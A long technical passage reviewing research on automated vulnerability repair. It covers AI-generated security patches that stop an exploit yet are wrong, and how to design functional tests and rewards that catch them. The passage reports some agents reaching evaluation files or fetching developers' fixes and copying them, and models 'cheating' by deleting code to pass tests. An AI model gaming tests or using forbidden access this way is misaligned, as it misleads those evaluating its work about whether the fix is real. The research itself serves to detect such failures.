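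GenProg and RSRepair (which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) each tried to repair the 778 versions that failed some but not all of the instructor's tests. GenProg found a plausible patch for 60% of them and RSRepair for 57%. For each tool, the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests.

To measure the effect of a smaller test suite, Smith and colleagues gave the tools 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the instructor's tests. Patches made with more tests passed more of the held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear but explained only a small part of the variation between patches.

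When a program already passed most of its tests, RSRepair was more likely to break behaviour checked by held-out tests than to fix it, and GenProg brought little improvement. This is worrying for vulnerability repair, because the program often passes its whole regression suite and fails only the exploit test.

Patches generated using the instructor's tests did far better on KLEE's tests than patches generated using KLEE's tests did on the instructor's, even though KLEE's suite covered every branch of the model solution. For example, one student's function was supposed to return the median of three numbers. Using KLEE's six tests, GenProg produced a version that returns the third number in most cases where the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests, with the input 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. The patch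 passed all six tests, but for 6, 2, 8 it returns 8 instead of 6. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's buggy original had failed one.

Two proposed remedies had little effect. Removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not change their results on held-out tests, and combining several patches by majority vote on the output usually didn't either. The students' own fixes did not generalise significantly better than the tools' patches. The programs were tiny and written by beginners, so the exact percentages may not carry over to large projects. Ten years later, *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025) repeated the study with language models and found that repair now improves held-out results on average, though some patches still fit only the tests used to guide the repair.

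### The same pattern in Java

GenProg's benchmark had faulty scripts, so the results might have been specific to that benchmark. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) used a different language and benchmark. They took 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in widely used Java projects. The bugs came from four projects with about 12,000 tests in total. They ran jGenProg and jKali, which are Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and Nopol, which repairs faulty conditions.

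The tools found 84 plausible patches for 47 bugs. One researcher compared each patch with the developers' fix and defended the verdict to a second researcher. They judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and left 12 undecided because they lacked expertise in the program. The tools correctly repaired only nine of the 224 bugs. The share of correct patches is higher than in the C study but still low, so working test scripts had not solved the problem. Martinez and colleagues treat a jKali patch as a sign that the tests probably check too little of that feature.

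In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) looked at patches that delete code in everyday development. They started from a record of failed builds (a build is the automatic compile-and-test run that follows a change to a project). They kept builds in which exactly one test failed or crashed, reran them to confirm the failure, and ended up with 1,918 builds from 674 Java projects.

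Before starting, they compared jKali with Arja-Kali, another Java version of Kali, which had 72 published patches for Defects4J. They found that 46 of these patches made the failing test pass but broke other tests. Arja-Kali had apparently checked its patches against only part of each test suite.

jKali found a plausible deletion for 52 of the 1,918 builds, or 2.7%. Kali had managed 26% on the C benchmark. Ginelli and colleagues suspect that the older benchmarks were small and selective, which seems plausible. Their figure is reassuring about typical projects, but it counts only what a single removal can achieve. An optimiser that can combine removals with new code has more ways to lose a feature and still pass.

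Two of the 52 builds got a correct patch. In one, from the security library pac4j, jKali forced a method to return nothing, and the developers had removed the method with the same effect. Ginelli and colleagues sorted the other 50 builds by the reason the wrong patch had passed:

| Reason | Builds |
|---|---|
| The suite tested too little | 24 |
| A test passed or failed unpredictably | 11 |
| The test itself was wrong | 9 |
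| The patch stopped the assertion from running | 6 |

The last reason, which is easy to miss when writing tests, is that a patch can make a test skip its own check. One test examined an object's "priority" field only if the object had one. jKali deleted the line that set the field, so the test skipped the check and passed. A test used in a reward should fail if it never reaches its assertion.

The unpredictable tests passed on a later run for reasons unrelated to the patch, so jKali counted irrelevant edits as repairs. Repeating the tests before accepting a patch would catch many of these cases.

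The developers' responses show when removing code was right or at least informative. In six of the 52 builds they removed code themselves, three times by undoing a recent change. In 19 they changed the test or its data and left the program alone. For example, one project had started trimming spaces from a command's output without updating the test. jKali deleted the trimming, which was the wrong repair but showed where the program and the test disagreed. A reward based on the outdated test would have scored the deletion above the correct program.

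Deletions are less dependable as a guide to where the bug is. In the C study, 13 of Kali's 24 incorrect patches changed the same line as the developers' fix. Ginelli and colleagues compared patches with developers' fixes for 14 Java builds where the developers had fixed the program itself, and found even a partial overlap in only 4. They recommend using such patches as hints for debugging and for improving the tests, not for finding the exact line to change.

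## How often today's AI security patches stop the exploit but are wrong

GenProg often removed features because deleting code was the easiest way to make a failing test pass. Language models can write new code, so they have less need to delete anything, and their patches usually look like a programmer's. That makes it harder to guess how many are wrong. Two studies from 2026 estimated this. In one, researchers ran the tests that developers had added with their own fixes. In the other, security experts read the patches.

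### 112 bugs and four checks

For the first study, Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects, including PHP, the text editor Vim and the network analyser Wireshark. Of these, 25 are in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. They included a bug only if the developers' fix came with new or substantially changed tests and the project could be built and tested in under half an hour.

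The repair agent gets the source code, a description of the bug, and the scripts that build the project and run its regression suite. In the main comparison it doesn't see the exploit. It has half an hour and at most 500 turns to write a patch. A script then runs four checks:

1. Build the patched project.
2. Run the exploit test ten times.
3. Run the regression suite.
4. Add the developer's test and run the whole suite again.

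Because the fourth check repeats the third, a patch that breaks an old test normally fails both.

Le and colleagues ran three of Anthropic's Claude models once each in the same agent program. The counts below are calculated from their percentages of 112.

| | Sonnet 4.0 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the exploit test | 87 (77.7%) | 95 (84.8%) | 101 (90.2%) |
| Pass the regression suite | 109 (97.3%) | 106 (94.6%) | 106 (94.6%) |
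| Pass the developer's test | 49 (43.8%) | 54 (48.2%) | 68 (60.7%) |
| Pass the exploit test but fail the developer's test | 38 | 41 | 33 |
| The same, as a share of patches that pass the exploit test | 43.7% | 43.2% | 32.7% |

If the exploit test had been the reward, about a third of the patches it accepted from the newest of these models would have failed the developer's test. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 24% and 42% from sampling error alone, and a second run of the same model would have produced somewhat different patches.

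Le and colleagues report that from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose by 12.5 percentage points for stopping the exploit and by 16.9 for the developer's test. They conclude that models are improving much faster at stopping exploits than at satisfying the developer's test, but their figures support this only for the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5.

A weaker claim does hold: the exploit test can show little further improvement. With Opus 4.7, only 11 of the 112 bugs lack a patch that passes the exploit test, while 44 lack one that passes the developer's test. Anyone who tracked progress by exploit passes alone would think the problem was nearly solved.

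### Why the regression suite hardly separates the patches

The 95% pass rate in the table's regression row covers all 112 patches, including those that failed to stop the exploit, so it is a poor measure of repair quality. An empty patch would probably score at least as well, since the vulnerable program already had those tests before anyone found the bug.

The `range()` bug in PHP shows why even a large suite may not help. PHP gives every value a numeric type code. Write $s$ for the code of a string, and $a$ and $b$ for the codes of the two endpoints. When either code is at least $s$, the faulty program decides between numbers and strings like this:

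$$a + b < 2s \;\Rightarrow\; \text{treat as numbers}, \qquad a + b \ge 2s \;\Rightarrow\; \text{treat as strings}$$

When both endpoints are strings, their codes add up to exactly $2s$, as intended. But a code one below $s$ and a code one above it also add up to $2s$, so the sum can reach the threshold when the endpoints are not both strings. The program then reads some other value as if it were a string.

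The guard patch checks the types just before this read. The old program never read a non-string on inputs it handled properly, so on those inputs the guard never fires and the output stays the same. The patch will therefore pass essentially any test that the old program passed, and PHP could have had ten times as many such tests without detecting that the patch is wrong.

The developers' test can catch it because the test's input comes from the faulty region. The title of the original bug report names `range(9.9, '0')` as the call that crashed PHP. The developers used this call in their test and added the correct output.

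The same reasoning applies whenever the exploit was the only test that failed before the repair. A regression suite checks behaviour that already worked, so it can catch a patch that does damage elsewhere in the program, but it can't show whether the patch gives the right result where the program used to go wrong.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the regression suite would improve a reward. Six of Opus 4.7's patches failed it. Suppose all six were among the 33 that stopped the exploit but failed the developer's test, which is the best case for the suite. A reward that required passing both the exploit test and the regression suite would have accepted 95 patches, and 27 of them (28%) would still fail the developer's test, compared with 33% without the regression suite.

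The developer's test makes the exploit test nearly redundant in this dataset. Across 734 outcomes from all their experiments, Le and colleagues found only one patch that passed the developer's test but failed the exploit test. This may be because many of the developers' tests, like the one for `range()`, include an input that triggers the bug. This is too little evidence to justify dropping the exploit test, because other developers may write tests that cover only ordinary use.

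The results also differ by language. For Sonnet 4.0, the percentages convert to these counts:

| Language | Patches that pass the exploit test | Of these, fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 23 of 25 | 14 (61%) |
| Go | 43 of 62 | 17 (40%) |
| Rust | 21 of 25 | 7 (33%) |

One possible reason for the poor result in C and C++ is that the bug description includes a sanitizer report, which shows where the program crashed and makes it easy to add a check right before that point. The group has only 25 bugs, so the exact percentage means little.

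### Mistakes in the developer's test

A patch that fails the developer's test can still be correct. Suppose the documentation for the `read_name` server didn't specify how to handle names that are too long. Its developers might decide to return an error and write a test that expects one. A patch that cut the name to 64 bytes would fail that test, even though another team might have chosen that behavior. The `range()` patch is clearly wrong, because PHP's documentation allows the call that the guard rejects. But some of Opus 4.7's 33 failures may be legitimate alternatives.

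Developers' tests can also be too weak. Le and colleagues say some may be incomplete, and an incomplete test accepts wrong patches. They recommend treating the pass rate on these tests as a lower bound on patch quality, but it would be a lower bound only if the tests never accepted wrong patches. The one-third figure is best read as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

The evaluation script can also cause false rejections, as in the Fiber project, where the agent and the developers had edited the same test file. Le and colleagues report that such collisions can affect up to about 32% of cases in a complete run, so an evaluation needs a remedy like theirs before its failures are good evidence that a patch is wrong.

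Other accidents let an agent pass without solving the problem. Le and colleagues describe three runs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which they left a channel open:

- With web access, the agent read the description of a bug in the compression package xz and then made four web requests, the last of which fetched the developers' fix.
- With the project's full version history available, it looked up an earlier fix for a related fault in the HTML sanitizer bluemonday and followed it almost line for line.
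- With permission to read the evaluation files for a PHP bug, it found the path to the developers' patch, and its own edits came out identical to that patch.

In the bluemonday case, the agent did what a sensible programmer would do with a bug that had come back, but its pass doesn't show whether it could have written the fix unaided. For the main experiments, Le and colleagues cut off internet access, replaced the history with a single commit and ran the agent under an account that could not read the evaluation files. They could not remove what the models had learned in training, and all these bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may do worse on new bugs.

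### What reviewers found in DARPA's contest

Expert review doesn't depend on one developer's test. A large body of reviewed patches comes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, in which seven automated systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing vulnerabilities in C and Java projects. The organisers had written most of the 63 target vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) officially reports that the teams found 54 of them and patched 43. These totals combine the successes of all seven systems and leave out the wrong patches they submitted.

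Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) looked at those in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Many of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the contest. For comparison with the finalists, they also ran two simpler tools, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on the same vulnerabilities. MultiRetrieval is a small agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Both tools got a working exploit and a crash report for every vulnerability, and each had three runs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than the language models in Le and colleagues' study.

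A script first checked that each patch compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the functional tests. Two experts then judged whether it was semantically correct.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated checks | 53 | 57 |
| Judged correct | 33 | 31 |
| Judged wrong | 20 (37.7%) | 26 (45.6%) |

These figures appear to count vulnerabilities rather than single patches, because Zhang and colleagues also give 33 and 31 as the numbers of vulnerabilities the tools could repair. If so, Claude Code passed the automated checks on 84% of the 63 vulnerabilities but repaired 52%. The figures also combine three runs, so a tool gets credit if any run produced a correct patch. The share of wrong patches in a single run may well have been higher.

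The automated checks also put the two tools in the wrong order. MultiRetrieval was ahead by four on the checks but behind by two after the review. These differences are small, but someone choosing a tool by these checks would have picked the one with fewer correct repairs.

Many of the wrong patches are subtler than the deletions that GenProg produced. For example, one patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave wrong colours along edges in the picture. It mishandled the neighbouring pixels used in converting between colour formats, and no functional test covered this.

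Another example comes from Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for handling archives. An archive could use symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, to reach outside the directory where the program unpacks it. A proper fix checks where each link leads and leaves its target unchanged. The faulty patch replaced relative links with absolute ones. A relative link gives a path from the link's own location, so it still works if someone moves the whole directory, but an absolute link keeps pointing to the old place. The patch blocked the attack but also changed the result of unpacking harmless archives.

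Zhang and colleagues name ten vulnerabilities for which a patch changed the program's behaviour in ways the functional tests missed. They don't give totals for each type of mistake, so it is unclear how many of the 20 and 26 failures changed a feature and how many left the vulnerability partly open. The reviewers also found many patches that left the vulnerability partly open. One patch for the PDF library PDFBox secured an XML parser but left out a critical setting. Patches for Wireshark confused the length declared in a packet with the length the program had verified, much like confusing `n` with `received` in `read_name`.

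When an input made a program loop forever, a common mistake was to add a fixed limit on the number of iterations. The program then stops and the test passes, but the cause of the endless loop is still there. If the limit is too low, it could also cut off a long but valid file.

Some patches introduced new faults. In the proxy program shadowsocks, a patch added an extra `break` statement that made part of the encoding code unreachable. In the Linux system manager systemd, a patch removed a call that frees memory, causing a leak.

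Deleting code was sometimes the right repair in this contest, too, because the organisers had planted backdoors in several projects and labelled them with a telltale string. Real vulnerabilities are rarely that easy to spot, which is one reason not to apply the contest's percentages to ordinary software.

### The finalists' own patches

The contest entries were more elaborate than the two comparison tools. The contest also penalised wrong submissions, so the teams had a reason to hold back doubtful patches. The teams' results varied widely. This table leaves out duplicate patches, and the accepted counts are calculated from the published percentages.

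| Team | Patches counted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 (83.8%) |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 (79.2%) |
| Theori | 63 | 20 (31.7%) |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 (23.3%) |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 (75.0%) |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 (33.3%) |

Altogether, the organisers accepted 99 of 202 patches. That total is misleading because Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two teams' systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly.

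Zhang and colleagues conclude that 16 to 21% of patches from the two highest-scoring teams were semantically incorrect, compared with 38 to 46% for the simpler tools. The real gap may be larger or smaller, because the simpler tools' rates cover only patches that had passed the automated checks, while the two teams' incorrect patches may include some that failed them.

*ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's report on its winning system (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), says that the system submitted 48 patches, of which 42 passed internal tests and 6 failed. After inspecting the patches by hand, the organisers gave points for 31. The other 11 patches that passed the tests, or 26%, earned no points, but this doesn't establish that all of them were wrong.

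But the table above includes only 37 of this team's 48 patches, so the other 11 were apparently duplicates or excluded for some other reason. That leaves six rejected patches. The organisers didn't disclose which ones they rejected, so these could be the six that failed the internal tests, six plausible patches that the inspectors found to be wrong, or some of each. If both accounts are accurate, the organisers rejected between zero and six of the 42 plausible patches as incorrect (at most 14%).

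The more accurate systems tended to check their patches more thoroughly, by trying several exploits for the same bug, fuzzing the patched program or asking a language model to criticise the patch. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and had all 11 of its patches accepted, though it may also have attempted easier bugs. Nobody has tested these measures separately, so it's unclear which helped. Even with twelve hours of fuzzing, 15 to 22% of the patches from Kumushi and Codex left the root cause in place.

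### How human patches compare

Human programmers also get security fixes wrong. Li, Shezan and colleagues cite a rate of 12% for security patches in general. Most of the rates for AI systems are higher, but they don't measure quite the same thing. The 12% leaves out patches that only break or change a feature, which the reviewers of the contest patches counted as wrong. Developers' patches have also usually gone through a project's own review before they are counted, while the AI patches came straight from the agent. A fair comparison would have reviewers judge both kinds of patch for the same bugs without knowing which is which.

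Le and colleagues' dataset can't fill this gap because it includes a bug only if the developers' patch passed all four checks, which makes human success 100% by construction. Developers do make mistakes, though. The bluemonday bug in the dataset was the return of a fault that the project's developers had dealt with before.

### When the agent can check its work against the exploit

Neither study trained a model on its tests, so the rates describe patches from existing models, which may have learned from similar tests elsewhere. Training against an exploit test could produce a different share of wrong patches. Two smaller experiments by Le and colleagues, both with Sonnet 4.0, at least show what happens when an agent gets more help with passing the tests.

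In one experiment, the researchers withheld the scripts for building the project and running its regression suite. C and C++ projects build in many different ways, so an agent without the scripts may struggle to test its own patch. Supplying them raised the number of C and C++ patches that passed the exploit test from 18 to 23 of 25, and the number that passed the developer's test from 7 to 9. In Go, where most projects build with the same standard command, the scripts made almost no difference.

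In the other, they gave the agent the exploit. For C and C++, this was a file of raw input that had crashed the program, and the pass rates on the exploit test and the developer's test did not change. A Go exploit is a short, readable program that calls the vulnerable function, so the agent can learn much more from it about what the test will check. Of 62 Go patches, the number that passed the exploit test rose from 43 to 59, and the number that passed the developer's test rose from 26 to 30.

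Each condition was run only once, so the four extra passes on the developer's test could be chance, though the sixteen extra passes on the exploit test are harder to explain that way. Before the agent saw the exploit, 17 of the 43 Go patches that passed the exploit test failed the developer's test. After it saw the exploit, at least 29 of 59 did.

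## Choosing tests that show the program still works

Functional tests can come from six sources. Most projects already have a regression suite, while the other sources require a person's time, computing power or a trusted fix. It therefore makes sense to start at the top of this table and work down.

| Source | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Nothing new | Damage to features that already had tests | Wrong results where the bug was |
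| Boundary tests | A known limit on valid input | Checks that are too strict or too loose | Faults far from the limit |
| Developer's test | Someone who knows the right result | Wrong results on inputs that used to fail | Whatever its writer didn't think of |
| Comparison with the original program | Many generated inputs | Lost features that used to work | Results the original also got wrong |
| Comparison with a reference patch | A fix that somebody trusts | Wrong results in the faulty region too | Mistakes in the reference patch |
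| General properties | A rule that holds for many inputs | Any result that breaks the rule | Wrong results that obey the rule |

Whoever builds the reward should run the exploit and the existing tests on the unpatched program before using any of them. If the exploit doesn't trigger the bug there, its failure on a patched program isn't evidence that the patch fixed anything. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that also requires the exploit to fail on the patched program and work again once the system removes the patch, so a broken build can't pass for a repair.

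*P2Patch* sorts exploit runs into three outcomes: the harm occurred, the program blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing test programs count as inconclusive and earn no credit. The same rule suits functional tests, where a reward script can repeat an inconclusive run or leave it unscored.

### Existing tests and the edge of valid input

The regression suite needs two checks before use. The first identifies tests that already fail. *P2Patch* counts a failing test against a patch only if the original program passes that test in a fresh run. The second uses an ordinary coverage tool to check whether any test executes the function that needs repair. If none does, the suite can't detect a patch that empties that function.

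Boundary tests use inputs just inside and just outside the valid range. They come next because they take little effort and wrong patches often put a limit in the wrong place. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes a bug in the smart-card library OpenSC that only such a test would find. The code read records from a buffer and subtracted each record's length, plus one, from the number of bytes left. It stopped if the length was greater than the number of bytes left, but not if the two were equal. In that case the result went below zero, and because the variable couldn't hold a negative number, it wrapped around to a very large one. The buggy program would have passed any test with a length well below or well above the limit.

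For the `read_name` server, which accepts names of up to 64 bytes, four tests are enough to separate the five patches:

- T1 is the exploit, with n = 200 and 200 bytes following. It passes if the sanitizer reports nothing.
- T2 sends n = 3 and "Ann", and requires the function to return "Ann".
- T3 is a second exploit, with n = 150 and 150 bytes following. It also passes if the sanitizer reports nothing.
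- T4 sends n = 64 and a 64-byte name, and requires the function to return the whole name.

| Program | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Patch A (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Patch B (deletion) | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Patch C (refusal) | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Patch D (special case) | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Patch E (over-restriction) | pass | pass | pass | fail |

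T2 removes patches B and C, T3 removes D, and T4 removes E. T4 also removes B and C, but T2 is still worth keeping because it helps with diagnosis. A patch that fails both has probably lost the feature, while a patch that fails only T4 has probably set the limit too low.

Other wrong patches still pass all four tests. For example, a patch that rejects only lengths above 100 overflows the buffer for lengths 65 to 100. A test with n = 65 would catch it, so 65 is a better choice than 150 for a second exploit.

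A patch that checks n against 64 but never against the number of bytes received also passes all four. Catching it requires a short message, such as n = 10 followed by only three bytes. The test should require an error, not just a clean sanitizer run, because many servers reuse one large buffer for incoming messages. Reading past the end of a short message may stay inside that buffer, in which case the sanitizer reports nothing and the function returns seven bytes left over from another sender's message.

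This function is small enough to test completely. There are 256 possible values of n, and testing each with 0 to 255 bytes received takes 65,536 messages, which a computer can process almost instantly. Most real programs are too large to test this way, but the faulty function within one is sometimes small enough.

### Writing the developer's test

If the developers have already fixed the bug, they may have written a test that can be reused. For a new bug, somebody has to write one by choosing an input from the faulty region that the program should handle and finding the correct output, as PHP's developers did with the `range()` call that crashed. If the program should refuse every input in that region, one test can require the refusal and another can check that the program handles a nearby valid input correctly.

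The test should require only what the documentation promises. For example, if the server's documentation didn't say how to handle overlong names, the test could accept either an error or the first 64 bytes of the name, but still reject an empty name.

### Comparing the patched program with the original

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares the results. When the two are the vulnerable program and its patched version, nobody has to write down expected answers, because the patched program should do what the original did on inputs that don't trigger the bug. Sarker and Lahiri call this regression-freedom checking.

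Write $V$ for the original program, $V_p$ for the program with patch $p$, and $\mathrm{Obs}(P, x)$ for whatever the tester records when program $P$ runs on input $x$. The benign inputs are those on which the original shows no crash or sanitizer report:

$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, x : V \text{ runs on } x \text{ without a crash or sanitizer report} \,\}$$

An input $x$ is a witness against the patch if

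$$x \in \mathcal{B} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Obs}(V, x) \neq \mathrm{Obs}(V_p, x)$$

One witness proves that the patch changed the program's behaviour. Finding none proves only that the inputs tried so far contain none.

Another OpenSC bug shows the benefit. The program converted a name to a number and used the number as a table index without checking that it was in range. The developers added the check, while a faulty candidate patch reversed a condition and rejected every name that converted successfully. The faulty patch compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the project's own tests, which didn't check this behaviour. But the original program creates a file for a valid name and the program with the faulty patch doesn't, so any valid name is a witness.

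In the `read_name` example, the message containing "Alice" is a witness against patches B and C, and a 40-byte name is a witness against patch E. Patch D has no witness, because it differs from the original only when n = 200, which crashes the original. Comparing patches with the original therefore can't replace testing them with a second exploit.

A comparison takes five steps:

1. Generate candidate inputs.
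2. Run each one on the original program with the sanitizer on, and discard those that crash.
3. Check that the remaining inputs reach the code the patch changed.
4. Run both programs on them and record what each does.
5. Remove differences that don't matter, such as memory addresses, and compare the rest.

Sarker and Lahiri record every value that the affected function writes to a variable, ignoring the order of the writes. They tested the method on 385 patches that stopped the exploit. Of these, 134 were developers' patches or equivalent to them. The other 251 were wrong patches, which they made by altering developers' patches, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one.

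The success of the comparison depended heavily on how the inputs were generated. The simplest method was to change bytes in the exploit. In the second, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, used the code and the crash report to generate inputs meant to reach the patch safely. In the third, the model read both versions of the program and predicted an input on which the two would behave differently, and the path it would take through each. A separate agent then turned the prediction into an actual input.

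| Source of inputs | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changing bytes in the exploit | 10% | 6% |
| Model given the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Model's predictions for the patch under test | 64% | 18% |
| Model's predictions for all patches, pooled | 71% | 30% |

Changing bytes probably does badly because the program often still crashes on a damaged file or rejects it long before reaching the patched code. The comparison also matters, since Sarker and Lahiri caught 6% of the wrong patches when they ran the patched programs on benign inputs and looked only for crashes and failed builds.

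Suppose 100 patches stop the exploit and a third of them are wrong, about the share Le and colleagues found for Opus 4.7. The third method would flag about 21 of the 33 wrong patches and 12 of the 67 correct ones. Pooling the predictions would flag two or three more wrong patches but also eight more correct ones, so it would be a poor choice if every flagged patch were rejected. The real rates could differ, because an agent's mistakes may not resemble a developer's patch with one condition reversed.

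### Random output and changes the fix should make

Some programs give different output each time they run, because they print the time, choose random numbers or depend on which thread finishes first. The tester can often prevent this by setting the clock and the random seed to fixed values. Where that isn't possible, running the program several times shows which results to ignore. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compiles and runs its reference program three times and discards any input whose output varies. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark that Meta (2025) released for repairing bugs found by fuzzing, also runs each input three times but discards only the values that vary, so it can still compare the others.

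Repeated runs don't reveal every field that should be ignored. A build identifier stays the same from run to run but changes whenever someone recompiles the program, so every patch appears to alter it. Meta therefore ignores any field whose name contains "build" or "time". Testers should decide what to ignore by running the original or reference program. If they used the patched program, a patch that made the output random could cause that output to be excluded from comparison.

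Intended changes are harder to handle. In a third OpenSC bug, a function released some memory when a request to the card succeeded and then used that memory. When the request failed, the function ignored the failure. The developers' fix released the memory and returned an error on failure. That is clearly better, but it changes what the program does on failed requests, which didn't crash the original, so the comparison flags the patch.

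Patch A can have the same problem. If the server keeps messages in one large buffer, the original program handles the short message with n = 10 without crashing and returns three real bytes and seven leftover ones. Patch A returns an error instead, so the message counts against the only correct patch of the five. This happens because "benign" means only that the detector detected no harm.

Sarker and Lahiri treat a witness as a reason for a developer to look at the patch. A developer can't review every patch when the reward is automatic, but somebody can settle each difference once by looking up what the program should do and storing the input with the right answer as a functional test. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a similar routine for seven new versions of a package that processes recorded signals. The developers compared the new versions with the original C programs on random records and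 added every difference to their permanent test suite. When all seven versions agreed with each other but not with the C program, the fault turned out to be in the C program.

### Comparing with a reference patch

If a trusted fix exists, the fixed program is a better oracle than the original because it also gives right answers where the original gave wrong ones. A bug in the mruby interpreter shows how much this can matter. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. In one case it miscounted and left them unpacked, so the interpreter treated the first argument as the array and read memory it shouldn't have.

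The developers corrected the compiler. An agent instead made the interpreter check that the first argument is an array. This stops the crash, but sometimes the first argument is itself an array. The interpreter then unpacks that array as if it held all the arguments, and the program silently computes the wrong answer. The original program does the same, so comparing each patch with it on this input would pass the agent's patch and flag the developers' fix. Comparing with the fixed program instead would flag the agent's patch and pass the developers' fix.

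Shen and colleagues built PatchBench around this kind of comparison. It has 213 repair tasks in C and C++, and a patch has to pass two sets of tests:

- The security tests run many inputs that trigger the same bug, and none may cause a sanitizer report.
- The functional tests run benign inputs, on which the patched program must cause no sanitizer report and must give the same final output as the reference program. It must also pass every project test that the reference program passes.

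These are the results for the three best of the 11 agents, as shares of all 213 tasks:

| Agent and model | Original exploit | Security tests | Functional tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |

Depending on the agent, 39 to 42% of the patches that stopped the original exploit failed another test. For all three agents, more patches failed the functional tests than the security tests. These tasks are harder than average, though, because Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report.

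A developer's reference patch can miss the cause of the bug or include unrelated edits that make correct patches look wrong. Shen and colleagues therefore inspected every fix by hand, dropped tasks whose fix missed the cause and removed unrelated edits from the others. The greater limitation is that new bugs have no reference patch, so this comparison suits benchmarks and training on old bugs but can't help an agent fix a new one.

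The tester also has to choose what to compare. For AutoPatchBench, Meta finds a function that calls both the code changed by the reference patch and the code changed by the new patch, then uses a debugger to compare the function's arguments, local variables and return value in the two patched programs. Shen and colleagues object that this can reject good patches, because two programs can give the same output with different intermediate values.

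The benchmark contains 136 bugs. For a first trial, Meta took 113 that need a change in only one function and ran several language models in a simple repair program. The models produced patches that compiled and stopped the exploit for around 60% of the bugs. After ten minutes of fuzzing and the comparison with the reference patch, patches for only 5 to 11% of the bugs were left. Security experts also reviewed the patches from one model, Llama 4 Maverick, that had survived the fuzzing:

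| Stage | Patches left |
|---|---|
| Compiled and stopped the exploit | 73 |
| Survived ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Matched the reference patch in the comparison | 12 |
| Judged correct by the experts | 5 |

The comparison rejected 32 of the 44 patches that had survived fuzzing, and the experts agreed with every rejection. But the experts also rejected seven of the 12 patches that the comparison accepted. Fuzzing therefore left 39 wrong patches, and the comparison left seven. This difference between the stages is more useful than the success rates, which are weak evidence about current agents because the models are old.

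The experts' review does not settle Shen and colleagues' objection, because there were only five correct patches. The comparison rejected none of them, but a method that rejected 45% of correct patches would also reject none of the five about one time in twenty.

Meta suggests using the same tools as a reward in reinforcement learning. Its trial gives a reason to include the comparison in that reward as well as the exploit. Some models "cheated" by changing or removing code so that the crash couldn't happen, and they did this more often when the repair program prompted them to retry in the same conversation. The later checks caught most of these patches.

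### Rules that need no reference answer

Sometimes nobody knows the right output for an input, but a general rule still has to hold. In property-based testing, the tester states such a rule, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. A good rule for `read_name` is the round trip, which requires the function to return the same name that was used to build the message, for any name of up to 64 bytes. Patch B breaks this rule for every name except the empty one, patch C for every name, and patch E for names longer than 16 bytes. Similar rules suit programs that compress and decompress data or save and load files.

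Metamorphic testing runs the program on two related inputs and checks how the results relate. For example, adding extra bytes after the end of a name should not change what `read_name` returns. This test is useless here because all five patches pass it. Patches B and C pass because they give the same result for every input. A better test changes the first letter of the name and checks that the first letter of the result changes in the same way. Patches B and C fail that test, and so does patch E on long names.

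A metamorphic test could also have caught the faulty patch to Apache Commons Compress, which replaced relative links with absolute ones. The test would unpack one archive into two directories and check that the links match. The patch would fail because absolute links contain the directory's name. The test's writer needs to know only that the destination shouldn't affect the links, not what any archive contains.

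The weakest general property is that valid input causes no memory error. It is worth checking because a patch can introduce a new fault, and the sanitizer is already in place. But patches B and C satisfy this property, and essentially the same check caught only 6% of the wrong patches in Sarker and Lahiri's experiment.

### More exploits for the same bug

The suite also needs a wider range of exploit inputs, which are usually generated by starting a fuzzer from the known exploit. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* uses a mode of the fuzzer AFL++ that makes small changes to the exploit and keeps only the inputs that still crash the program. Most of these inputs reach the same bug by a different path, but a few may trigger another bug, which a patch for the first one shouldn't have to fix.

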